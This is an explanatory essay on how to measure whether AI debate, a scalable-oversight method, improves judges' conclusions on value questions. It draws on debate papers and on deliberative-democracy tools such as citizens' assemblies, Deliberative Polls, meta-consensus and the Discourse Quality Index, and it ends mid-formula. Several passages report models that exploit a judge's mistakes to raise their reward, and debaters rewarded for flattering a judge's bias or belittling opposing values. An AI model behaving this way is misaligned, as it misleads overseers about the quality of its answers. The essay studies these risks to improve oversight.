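# Measuring deliberation quality when AI debate is used to oversee answers to questions of value

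## What is AI debate, and why is it harder to assess on questions of value?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems more capable than the people training them. It is a form of scalable oversight, a family of methods that aim to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check.

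Such methods are needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training makes the highly scored kind of output more likely. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when people cannot tell a true answer from a false one, the model learns to sound truthful, whether or not its answers are true. Debate adds a second, equally capable system that wins by exposing flaws in the first system's answer.

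Researchers have mostly tested AI debate on factual questions, whose answers someone could in principle check against the world or a proof. But the 2018 proposal was about teaching AI systems human goals and preferences, and many of the questions this raises are value questions. These are questions about what is right, fair or worth choosing, and facts alone do not settle them. One example is whether an AI assistant should keep a secret that a user has confided. There is no established correct answer to compare with the judge's conclusion, so it is unclear how anyone could tell whether a debate had improved that conclusion or only changed it.

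### One debate, from question to verdict

Irving and colleagues explain the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater answers Alaska and the other answers Bali. They then take turns making short statements. A judge who likes warm weather leans towards Bali until the first debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when it reaches a set limit or when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge then follows an instruction, such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing, and names one debater the winner and the other the loser.

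Such a debate leaves out many considerations, such as Bali's beaches and the Alaskan summer. Irving and colleagues defend this by describing all possible arguments and replies as a tree, in which a debate follows a single path. If both debaters are strong, each chooses the arguments most likely to win, so the outcome of that path is evidence about the rest of the tree.

The case for debate draws on an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, the judge is a fast algorithm *H* (one that runs in polynomial time). Alone, *H* can answer only the questions *q* in the class P. If one debater may supply a piece of evidence *x* for *H* to check, *H* can answer questions in NP, which have the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts". If an opponent may then answer with any *y*, this adds another level, with questions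 of the form "there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts". With enough turns, the game reaches PSPACE, a much larger class that includes perfect play in many board games. In theory, a limited judge can therefore supervise debaters far more capable than itself. But the analogy assumes that the judge, though limited, makes no errors, which is a generous assumption about people, especially on moral questions.

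In experiments, researchers usually assign the answers, so one debater has to defend a wrong one. Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The judge was human, as were the debaters in the main experiment. The judge first wrote down a probability for each of two answers, and both debaters submitted opening statements without seeing each other's. In each round that followed, the judge commented, then debater A replied, then debater B. Turns were limited to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted verbatim from the story. At each turn the judge revised the probabilities and chose whether to stop or accept a small penalty for another round. Later designs are often simpler. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) gave AI models all the roles and fixed the length at three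 rounds. They also tried an "open" version, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other takes the opposite side.

When debate is used to train the debaters, the judge's verdict becomes their reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a debater called Alice solves a mathematics problem, and a critic called Bob argues that the solution is wrong. The researchers sample the judge's vote eight times. Each debater's reward is their share of the votes, so a six-to-two split in Alice's favour gives her 0.75 and Bob 0.25, less any deduction for exceeding a word limit. Training then makes the kinds of solution and criticism that receive higher rewards more likely. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged. The correct answers play no part in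 the reward, so the debaters learn what wins only from the judge.

To find out whether the opponent in a debate adds anything, researchers need a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for this purpose. A single AI system or person, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time and allow it twice the text per round, so that the judge reads as much as in a debate. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a persuasive but unreliable adviser has nobody to contradict it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to ordinary use of a chatbot, where one person reviews one model's answer and decides whether to accept it. The even split between right and wrong answers is harsher than ordinary use, though, since a decent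 model is right more than half the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) relax this with "open consultancy", which includes only cases where the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen.

### The premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie

The hope that debate rewards honesty rests on one claim by Irving and colleagues: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a debater who lies against a competent opponent loses, and training a system to win amounts to training it to tell the truth. They present this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

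"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a game about a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the debaters see and the judge does not. Alice says, truthfully, that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob has to defend "dog", so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Every lie Bob tells has to fit the rest of the picture, and the dispute narrows until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal to the judge. In informal play the honest side usually won. The liar loses because there is a picture to check claims against and the judge can see a piece of it. It is hard to say what evidence could play the same role in a dispute over whether loyalty outweighs candour.

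Irving and colleagues concede that "it is easy to be skeptical that debate works for complex moral questions", even for someone who believes it works for questions about cats and dogs. They ask whether people can be argued out of moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. To test this, they suggest choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, and measuring how the bias changes as debates lengthen from one step to two and then three. They also list experiments on value judgement with human judges as future work.

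Their more general worry about judges is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion rather than by whether it is valid. A debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes may be impossible to defeat. They consider several remedies, including majority votes of several judges, extra weight for people who judge well, training, and knowing which questions people cannot judge with confidence. A follow-up essay, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), describes debate as an amplifier. Debate leaves a biased judge less biased if the judge is willing to adjust once someone points the bias out, but it makes a judge who welcomes statements that flatter the bias worse, because a debater trained to win will supply them. The essay offers this as an intuition that still needs experiments. If it is right, the same protocol could improve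 one person's moral judgement and damage another's, and both might feel they had heard a good argument.

The word "lie" is also ambiguous. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, observe that experiments with an answer key treat lying as defending the answer marked wrong. In the ordinary sense, a speaker lies only if they believe their claim is false. A debater sincerely convinced of a wrong answer might argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one, and the supposed advantage of honesty would disappear. A value question has no marked answer, and two debaters could hold opposite positions without either lying. The premise would then have to become something like "it is harder to defend a worse value judgement than to expose it". That may be true, but it is a different claim, and the photograph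 game doesn't support it.

### Scoring a verdict without an answer key

On factual questions, assessing a debate is simple in principle. The researchers start from questions with a ground truth, an answer that everyone accepts as correct independently of the judge, and count how often the judge picks it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for instance, found that human judges went from 41.3% correct to 57.6% after reading debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic has since superseded. Michael and colleagues also used a finer score that takes account of confidence:

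*S* = log₂(*p*\*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p*\* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who extends the debate twice scores about −0.42 if they end 80% sure of the right answer, and about −2.42 if they end 80% sure of the wrong one. The best possible score is zero, and judges do best on average by reporting what they believe.

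Now suppose a man tells an AI assistant, in confidence, that he has stopped taking his heart medication. His wife uses the same assistant and asks it whether he is keeping up his treatment. One debater argues that the assistant should keep the secret, the other that it should tell her, and the judge ends up giving 80% probability to keeping it. The formula uses the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, but here there is no answer key to say which answer that is. An experimenter could poll a thousand people, or a panel of ethicists, and use the majority view as the key. But the score would then measure agreement with that majority, and a debate that led the judge to notice something the majority had overlooked, and so disagree with it, would count as a failure.

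The case also raises factual questions, such as how dangerous it is to stop this particular drug and whether the company that runs the assistant promised its users confidentiality. A cardiologist or a copy of the terms of service could answer those. How far a duty of confidentiality holds when silence may lead to a death, and how much say a competent adult should have over his own treatment, are value questions. A judge who thought the drug was optional and then learns that stopping it can kill may switch sides without changing any values. Another judge may accept every medical fact from the start and switch because one debater made betrayal sound worse. An observer who sees only the verdicts can't tell these two changes apart. Researchers can and should score the first judge's medical beliefs for accuracy, but even a perfect score wouldn't determine which side the judge should choose.

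Most questions that matter in practice are mixed in this way. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI agent that carries out a social science research project and must repeatedly choose among several plausible options. They note that such tasks often have "inherently subjective or fuzzy descriptions", so a human has to check the result. Formal work on debate, including theirs, treats the human's answers to small questions as a black box that the protocol uses. If those answers reflect a moral prejudice, the mathematics does not remove it.

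Some questions of value have a partial answer key. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an experiment in which researchers sent out about 5,000 résumés, some under white-sounding names and some under African American-sounding names. Otherwise identical résumés drew different response rates. Nobody knows whether a given applicant ought to get a call, but most people would agree that the answer should not depend on the name, so a debate that shrinks the gap has improved the decisions in that respect. This kind of test isn't available for the man with the heart medication, because his case has no comparable feature that everyone agrees should make no difference.

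The lack of an answer key matters even more in training. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model in 2026 against the same judge without a critic, its reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. They could see this only because mathematics problems have right answers, which they used for evaluation but not for the reward. On a value question, they would see only the rising reward, which would look like progress. Their debate version did much better, but they warn that tasks involving value judgements "may behave differently", since without an objective standard a judge may find it substantially harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones.

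### Citizens' assemblies, Deliberative Polls and two kinds of measure

Political scientists have faced a version of this problem for longer. In deliberative democracy, a collective decision gets its legitimacy from deliberation and not from votes alone. Deliberation is discussion in which people give and weigh reasons before deciding. Anyone who organises such discussions has to explain what the discussions achieve, usually on issues where no one can look up the right policy.

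The best-known format is the citizens' assembly, in which a public authority selects ordinary citizens at random to learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, tracked 716 deliberative processes of this general kind in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 participants. It reports that authorities often use them for complex, value-based or long-term issues. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 considered abortion. The French climate convention of 2019 and 2020 was given a clear example of a mixed question. In the OECD's summary, it had to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 40% by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice".

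A Deliberative Poll emphasises measurement. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, devised the method in 1988, and organisers have since run more than 150 polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the procedure. Organisers first survey a random, representative sample of the public, then invite members of the sample to spend a weekend together and send them balanced briefing materials. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, question competing experts and politicians, and answer the original survey again at the end, without having to agree on anything.

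Stanford presents the changes as the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become better informed and more engaged. The numbers alone can't justify that interpretation. In a 2007 poll in Sofia on policy towards the Roma, the share who wanted the Roma to live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%, while the share who agreed that Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and disease that affect everyone" rose from 60% to 69%. Many readers will call the first shift an improvement and hesitate over the second, yet both happened over the same weekend. Any reason to trust the changes has to come from something else, such as the balance of the briefing, the quality of the discussion, or a standard for what makes one value judgement better than another.

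Researchers have therefore developed two kinds of measure. Process measures use the transcript to score how people argue, such as whether speakers give reasons for their demands or treat opponents with respect. Outcome measures use surveys before and after the discussion to score how people's judgements, or the reasons behind them, changed. The Sofia figures are the simplest kind of outcome measure, because they show only that opinions changed. More ambitious outcome measures test whether people's opinions came to fit their reasons more closely.

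Both kinds of measure can be applied to AI debate, but process measures can reveal less about how the decision was made. In a citizens' assembly, the people who argue also decide, so the transcript shows some of how they reasoned. AI debaters argue to win, and in many protocols the judge reads without commenting. A process measure then scores only what the judge reads, so evidence about the judge's own reasoning has to come from questions put to the judge before and after the debate.

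## What would make one conclusion on a value question better than another?

A measure of deliberation can show improvement only if someone has first defined improvement. Political theorists haven't agreed on a definition. Niemeyer, in *Intersubjective Reasoning and the Formation of Metaconsensus*, complains that they have argued at length about how a discussion should run but have been vague about what it should produce. There are at least five serious candidate definitions, and the same debate can rate differently under each. A useful test is the case of the man with the heart medication, in which a judge decides whether an AI assistant should keep his secret or tell his wife.

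### Correct whatever anyone thinks

The most demanding view is that some answers to value questions are correct no matter how people arrive at them. Epistemic democracy is the political version of this view. Joshua Cohen set it out in 1986 with three elements: a standard of correctness independent of the vote, votes that express beliefs about what the standard requires, and voters who revise those beliefs when they learn what others think. David Estlund argues that democratic decisions have authority partly because the procedure that produces them tends to get things right. Hélène Landemore adds that large and varied groups tend to get things right because their members approach a problem in different ways.

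Condorcet's jury theorem provides some mathematical support. It assumes that *n* people vote independently and that each is right with probability *p*. If *p* is above one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as *n* grows. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 84% of the time if *p* = 0.55 and about 16% of the time if *p* = 0.45. Nobody has a record of how often people have been right about secrets like the husband's, so nobody knows whether *p* is above or below one half for such questions.

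This lack of access is the main objection to the standard. Estlund replies that a procedure that reliably avoids what practically everyone counts as disasters, such as famine and genocide, probably has some skill at less obvious questions too. The résumé experiment supports a similar inference, since most people agree that an applicant's name shouldn't matter. But a judge could reliably avoid agreed errors and still be poor at the disputed part of a question. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* leaves the philosophical dispute open but says that good in this objective sense is "not yet available as a target for AI training".

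If a debate improves judges by this standard, they should make fewer of the errors everyone recognises, and those who began on opposite sides should move closer together. If judges simply adopted the more skilful debater's position, that would count against the debate. Convergence alone is weak evidence of improvement, because a shared prejudice also makes people converge.

### What fair argument could justify

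For Jürgen Habermas, a conclusion is better if it could survive an exchange of reasons among everyone affected by it. In Niemeyer's summary, the force of those reasons alone brings the participants to complete agreement. Cohen later applied a similar test to democratic decisions, which he said are legitimate only if they could be "the object of free and reasoned agreement among equals". Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, quote this as the classic statement. The agreement is hypothetical, so a judge who decides to tell the wife needs a reason that her husband could accept in a fair argument, perhaps that she is making plans that depend on his health.

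Critics object that real discussions rarely come near these conditions. Bächtiger, Steenbergen and colleagues (2010) report that research suggests this, although groups sometimes do surprisingly well. Iris Marion Young makes a more fundamental objection. She argues that when people aim at unity and the common good, they easily mistake the interests of the powerful for the common good, and they ask disadvantaged people to set aside their particular concerns and the personal stories through which they express them. Defenders can answer that an ideal still helps observers find faults, because they can look for threats, rank and exclusion. They can add that Young needs some idea of fair discussion to say what is wrong with an unfair one.

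AI debate fits this standard awkwardly. The debaters cannot concede without losing, and the husband and wife aren't present, so only the judge is open to persuasion. An experimenter can check whether the judge's verdict follows the reasons. It should stay the same if the two sides swap speaking order or writing style. It should also stay the same if the judge learns that most other judges disagree, because changing it for that reason alone would be conformity. If the verdict flips in any of these tests, something other than the argument was responsible. Researchers can run a similar check on questions with known answers. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), for example, examines whether deliberately introduced rhetorical strategies give one side of a debate an advantage.

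### Coherence after reflection

John Rawls described a method that one person can follow alone. The person starts with their most confident judgements about particular cases, and with principles that seem to explain those judgements. Where a judgement and a principle conflict, the person revises one or the other, and continues until the judgements and principles fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. Suppose the judge believes that an AI assistant must never reveal a confidence, but also that a nurse who heard the same confession should warn the wife. The judge then has to find a relevant difference between nurses and AI assistants, or revise one of the two beliefs.

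"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" uses the term more broadly. It defines the right answer as the one a person would give if someone had pointed out their biases and they had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. According to the essay, humans may not have such an answer. It quotes Sugden's remark that a person is not "a neoclassically rational entity" trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. If there is no such entity, removing a person's errors may leave several answers or none.

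A more familiar complaint is that prejudices can be coherent. A judge who thinks a husband's health is none of his wife's business may hold consistent opinions. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that the person must also consider rival principles and the best arguments for them, which philosophers call *wide* reflective equilibrium. A good debate could supply those rivals. This still doesn't guarantee that everyone will reach the same conclusion, and according to the essay, people and cultures will probably go on disagreeing even after ideal reflection. Where they do, it suggests that an AI system choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or return the question to people for more deliberation.

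If a debate has made a judge more coherent, their verdict should conflict less with their answers to related cases, including cases the debate never mentioned. A judge who changes their verdict on the medication but keeps every conflicting belief has not become more coherent. If judges settle on different positions depending on which case they hear first, each judge may be coherent, but their coherence gives no reason to prefer one position to another.

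### What a better-informed person would conclude

James Fishkin's standard, which underlies the Deliberative Poll, compares people's conclusions with the ones they held when they were less informed. He asks what people would think if they had reasonably accurate information, heard each side's arguments answered, met people with other positions, weighed the merits sincerely, and gave an argument the same hearing whoever offered it. By this standard, a conclusion is better because of the conditions in which someone reached it, so two people can both reach better conclusions and still disagree.

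This makes part of the change easy to check. A judge who changes sides because they learn that stopping the drug can kill passes the check. A judge who already knew the medical facts and still changed sides is harder to classify. The debate may have raised a consideration they had never thought of, which is also a kind of information, or one debater may have written better. An experimenter could give other judges the same facts and arguments in a plain briefing, without a contest. If they reach about the same conclusions, the content probably changed the first judges' minds. If only the debate changes judges' minds, or if judges change their minds without learning anything, the informed-judgement interpretation loses most of its support.

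No selection of information is neutral. A table of death rates and an account of a widow's first year alone may both be accurate but may sway a judge to different degrees. Organisers can ask advocates of each side to vet the material, which removes the crudest bias. They can also prepare two briefings that both sides accept and see whether people draw the same conclusion from each. If they don't, the group has no single "informed judgement" on the question.

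### Agreement about what is in dispute

Dryzek and Niemeyer start from the fact that people who deliberate well often still disagree. They propose meta-consensus, which is agreement about the disagreement. A policy view has three parts, namely the values a person puts first, their beliefs about what each option would do, and their preference among the options. Each has its own kind of meta-consensus:

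- **Normative meta-consensus** exists when people recognise each other's values as legitimate, though they rank them differently.
- **Epistemic meta-consensus** exists when they accept that disputed beliefs are credible and relevant, though they don't share them.
- **Preference meta-consensus** exists when they agree which options are acceptable and how the choice among them is structured.

Their main example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through World Heritage rainforest in northern Australia. "Pragmatists" put the local community first, thought the road helped it, and wanted the road open. "Preservationists" put the environment first, thought the road harmed it, and wanted the road closed. "Optimists" also put the environment first, but wanted the road open because they believed tourism would increase support for protecting the rainforest. A poll on whether to open the road would group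 the Optimists with the Pragmatists, even though their values are closer to those of the Preservationists.

Twelve citizens deliberated about the road as a jury. At the start, none of five options was the first choice of more than four jurors, and the jurors widely assumed that any gain for the community had to come at the environment's expense. By the end, they found claims that the road benefited the community less credible, and fewer of them saw the two values as opposed. They still disagreed, with seven now wanting the road closed, but the question was clearer to them. They had come to see the real choice as closing the road or leaving it open in any form, since any open road would bring further development.

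This kind of clarity also has a mathematical benefit. Suppose three judges rank three options for the assistant: keep the secret, urge the man to tell his wife, and tell her directly.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | keep | urge | tell |
| Judge 2 | urge | tell | keep |
| Judge 3 | tell | keep | urge |

By two votes to one, "keep" beats "urge", "urge" beats "tell", and "tell" beats "keep". These majority preferences form a cycle, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. Now suppose all three judges agree that the issue is how much the assistant discloses, so that "urge" lies between the other two options. Their first choices stay the same, but Judge 3 now ranks "tell" first, "urge" second and "keep" third. The rankings are now single-peaked, which means that each judge likes an option less the further it lies to either side of their favourite.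 "Urge" beats both alternatives, and the order of voting no longer matters.

Meta-consensus can also form when values conflict much more sharply. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a dialogue on HIV policy in Colorado among 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. The activists wanted to treat AIDS as a public health issue, while the Christians saw it as entirely a moral one. Neither side converted the other, but both signed a statement that prevention should suit communities with "a range of moral perspectives". They also consented to measures that one side or the other still found objectionable, including moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay men.

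The first of two serious objections is that people can manufacture meta-consensus. Before a Deliberative Poll on whether Australia should become a republic, participants' preferences already lined up along a single dimension, and deliberation did not make them line up more closely. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that campaigners had produced this alignment by presenting the proposal as a "politician's republic". Deliberation did change the main dimension, from elitist against non-elitist to republic against monarchy, but a score of how well preferences line up would not have shown this. Dryzek and Niemeyer propose asking how a meta-consensus arose, using conditions of fair argument like those of Habermas, but this brings back the difficulties of that standard.

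Second, meta-consensus doesn't choose between verdicts. If two judges recognise the same considerations but one keeps the secret and the other tells the wife, they do equally well by this standard. Dryzek and Niemeyer also don't want meta-consensus to cover Nazi values or "crackpot science", and they warn that admitting racist values too early could weaken a campaign against discrimination. Someone therefore has to decide which values deserve recognition before agreement on them can count as progress. Dryzek and Niemeyer can fairly reply that they offer a modest aim for people who will not agree, and that meta-consensus makes joint decisions easier even when it doesn't settle which verdict to choose.

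A single judge would show meta-consensus by rating the losing side's values as legitimate and its disputed beliefs as credible. Across several judges, the considerations they recognise should become more alike, even if their verdicts don't. *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) pairs meta-consensus with "inter-subjective rationality", roughly the idea that people who share reasons should tend to share conclusions. That idea later became the basis of the Deliberative Reason Index. If a judge comes away thinking that only a fool could care about confidentiality, that counts against the debate. This is a real danger in AI debate, because a debater rewarded only for winning has an incentive to belittle the other side's values. Dryzek and Niemeyer note that adversarial procedures such as Anglo-American trials can encourage advocates to do the same.

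### The judge as the source of correctness in debate theory

Theorists who prove results about AI debate needed a definition of the correct answer that a theorem could use, so they based it on the judge's judgement instead of choosing among these standards. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that drafts a long contract, in which every passage has to be correct, "where correctness is defined by human judgement".

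In the model, a human, written as an oracle *O*, answers small yes-or-no questions, and the theory treats those answers as given. A procedure *M* determines which small questions to ask about a large question *x* and how to combine the answers. The correct answer to *x* is *M*ᴼ(*x*), the result of carrying out the whole procedure with the human's answers. For a question about a contract, that would mean carefully reading every clause. Under the paper's assumptions, a debate between two competing debaters lets a judge reach the same result with a fixed number of human answers, however long the full procedure is.

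This resembles reflective equilibrium, and the 2023 paper describes the target as something that "extremely extensive human reflection" could verify. But the model requires only that someone can query the small answers, not that those answers be coherent, informed or fair.

Later protocols add a condition called stability. The name suggests a judge who keeps giving the same answer, but it refers to the structure of an argument. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a debater called Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and an agreed rule combines their truth values. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of coming out wrong. Her breakdown is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε* and however the errors are correlated,

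P(the combined answer is wrong) ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

If the claim needs ten subclaims to all be true, *ρ* is 10, and a 5% error rate in each can make the conclusion wrong up to half the time. If it needs only a majority, and two thirds of many subclaims are true, *ρ* is 4 and the conclusion can be wrong up to 20% of the time. A July 2026 revision corrected a mistake in the definition that had undermined the main theorem.

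An honest Alice needs a stable breakdown to be sure of winning, but her opponent, Bob, can defeat a false claim on average without one. The protocol therefore errs on the side of rejecting good arguments. In the more direct 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice loses at once if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive. Their example is a claim that rests on 50 of 99 published papers, where one bad paper would reverse the result.

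The authors think this is a natural demand where human judgements are fuzzy, and it often is, but on value questions it isn't neutral. Some moral arguments depend on every condition in a long list being met. For example, silence is right only if the man is competent, nobody else is in danger, and so on. A few mistakes matter less in an argument that weighs many pros and cons, so a strict limit on *ρ* will tend to favour weighing, whether or not it is the better way to decide. Weighing has its own problem, because considerations overlap. "He would feel betrayed", "he would stop trusting the assistant" and "it broke its promise" may be largely the same consideration. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate has no good solution for combining such correlated evidence.

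### When the judge's answers move

The 2023 model allows for people who waver. It gives each small question a fixed probability of a "yes" and treats every answer as an independent draw, so taking the majority of many answers removes most of the noise. If someone says yes 60% of the time, the majority of 101 draws will be yes about 98% of the time.

Repetition does not correct an order effect. Suppose the judge answers yes to "Is breaking the confidence worse than leaving her uninformed?" 90% of the time when the debater for secrecy speaks first, and 30% of the time when that debater speaks second. Over 101 repetitions, a laboratory that always uses the first order will almost certainly get a majority for yes, and one that always uses the second will almost certainly get a majority for no. Both laboratories become more confident without becoming more correct. Randomising the order with equal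 odds gives yes 60% of the time, but that figure depends on the odds the laboratory chose as well as on the judge's values. The theorist could treat the order as part of the question, and the mathematics would apply again. But there would then be two questions with two correct answers, and no reason to call either answer the judge's real view.

Framing can remove the guarantee. The 2025 theorem covers questions for which the judge's small answers would support a complete argument for "yes" or a complete argument for "no", but never both. Suppose a judge agrees that betraying a confidence would be wrong here and, when the other debater rephrases the choice, that leaving the wife in danger of sudden widowhood would be wrong here. Both sides may then have an argument that the judge would accept in full. If so, the theorem doesn't apply, because the theory no longer defines a correct answer.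 The debate would still produce a winner, but quite possibly one determined by when the judge encountered each framing.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed testing debate by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If each new statement still changes that opinion at the end, they say, "the model is not working". A settled opinion is weaker evidence that debate is working, because the first framing the judge heard may have settled it.

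*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a plan for arguing that a debate-trained system is safe, makes the same distinction between random and systematic errors. Random errors should average out during training, so the paper focuses on systematic ones, such as those that come from playing on biases or emotions. Researchers could compare human judgement with the truth in mathematics, but the paper cautions that the result may not carry over to domains where nobody can check the answer. For a value question, calling a judge's preference for the first framing an error also requires an account of what the judge should have answered.

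### If the judge defines the right answer, can a debate mislead?

The objection is easy to state. If the right answer is whatever the judge ends up endorsing, every debate succeeds by definition.

This criticism of debate theory is half right. The theory does separate the verdict at the end of one debate from *M*ᴼ(*x*), the result of the full procedure. Suppose the judge would refuse to keep any secret that put a child at risk, but neither debater mentions that the husband drives his children to school every day. The judge endorses silence and is wrong by their own standards, so a debate can mislead about a large question.

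The theory counts the judge's answers to the smallest questions as correct. If a judge believes that a wife has no standing to ask about her husband's health, "no" is the correct answer to that question, and everything built on it inherits the prejudice. A defender may say that this is a sensible division of labour, in which debate extends human judgement to larger questions and improving that judgement is a separate job. The safety case sketch takes roughly this position, and describes getting good human input as likely to be one of the hardest parts. The reply is reasonable, but it means that a proof about debate does not yet show whether debate's conclusions on value questions are good.

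Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to allow for mistakes in the judge's answers to small questions. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions, without knowing which. Alice's opponent may then overrule up to that fraction of the judge's answers, and Alice wins only if her argument survives. Whether this assumption holds depends heavily on which questions are counted, because a judge who rarely errs on ordinary questions may err often on the strange ones that trained debaters choose.

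In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could check *ε* by experiment when many of the questions have no ground truth. Irving replied that researchers can sometimes compare the judge's answers with more accurate ones from larger teams with more time and expertise. This helps on a value question only if more time and expertise improve value judgements, an assumption that Fishkin and Rawls have to defend in different ways. When no such comparison is possible, Irving suggested raising *ε* until the method stops making progress and then lowering it slightly. This sets *ε* by what is practical and leaves the judge's real error rate unknown.

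The evaluation stops being circular once someone commits to a standard and compares the verdict with something that the judge's endorsement doesn't determine. Both the comparison and the result that would count against a debate depend on the standard.

| Standard | Compare the verdict with | Measurable sign of improvement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness independent of the procedure | Errors that nearly everyone recognises | Fewer such errors, and less distance between judges who began on opposite sides | Judges follow the more skilful debater |
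| Acceptability under fair argument | The same arguments with order and style swapped | The verdict stays the same, and the judge gives a reason the losing side could accept | The verdict follows the swap, or follows news of how others voted |
| Coherence after reflection | The judge's answers to related and new cases | Fewer conflicts among those answers | Only the verdict changes, or the order of cases decides where the judge settles |
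| Better-informed judgement | Verdicts of people who read the same material without a contest | More accurate factual beliefs, and similar verdicts in both groups | The verdict moves although the judge has learned nothing |
| Meta-consensus | The considerations that other judges recognise | Judges on both sides accept the same values as legitimate and the same beliefs as credible | Judges dismiss the losing side's values, or agree only because the debaters left something out |

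## Can the quality of a debate be scored from its transcript?

*Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), the standard tool for scoring a political discussion from its transcript. The DQI turns Habermas's standard of fair argument into a set of scales, most of which trained coders can apply fairly consistently to politicians' speeches. But a high score is weak evidence that anyone reached a better conclusion, and AI debaters can score highly on several scales without being open to persuasion.

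### From Habermas's rules to a coding sheet

Steenbergen and colleagues drew six rules from Habermas's idea that a conclusion should survive an exchange of reasons among everyone it affects. The rules are that everyone may take part, and that speakers justify their claims, consider the common good, treat others with respect, look for agreement, and mean what they say. The index covers the first five. They left out the last, which Habermas calls authenticity, because coders would have to guess at a speaker's true preferences.

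Coders work through a transcript speech by speech, counting each interruption as a separate speech. They score only the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not be decided. They code each speech with a demand on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Speaker objects to an interruption, or a formal ruling cuts them off | Speaker can speak normally | | |
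| Level of justification | No reason | A reason with no link to the demand, or only an illustration | One complete reason | Two or more complete reasons |
| Content of justification | Mentions the interests of particular groups | Neutral | Appeals to the common good, as the greatest good for the greatest number (2a) or as help for the worst off (2b) | |
| Respect for groups the policy would help | Only negative remarks | No explicit remarks either way | At least one positive remark | |
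| Respect for others' demands | Only negative remarks | No explicit remarks either way | At least one positive remark | |
| Respect for counterarguments | Ignores them | Mentions and disparages them | Mentions them neutrally | Mentions and values them |
| Constructive politics | Holds to a position | Offers a compromise that belongs to another debate | Offers a compromise on the matter at hand | |

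A reason is complete if the speaker shows how the proposal would promote or damage something that matters. The speaker can leave the link unstated if everyone present would clearly understand it. A single positive remark earns the top code for respect, even when hostile remarks surround it. The designers considered weighing positive remarks against negative ones, but found that coders had trouble doing this reliably.

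To test the index, two of its designers independently coded a five-hour debate on women's issues in the British House of Commons in February 1998. They found 56 speeches with a demand and agreed on 461 of 504 coding decisions, or 91.5%. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

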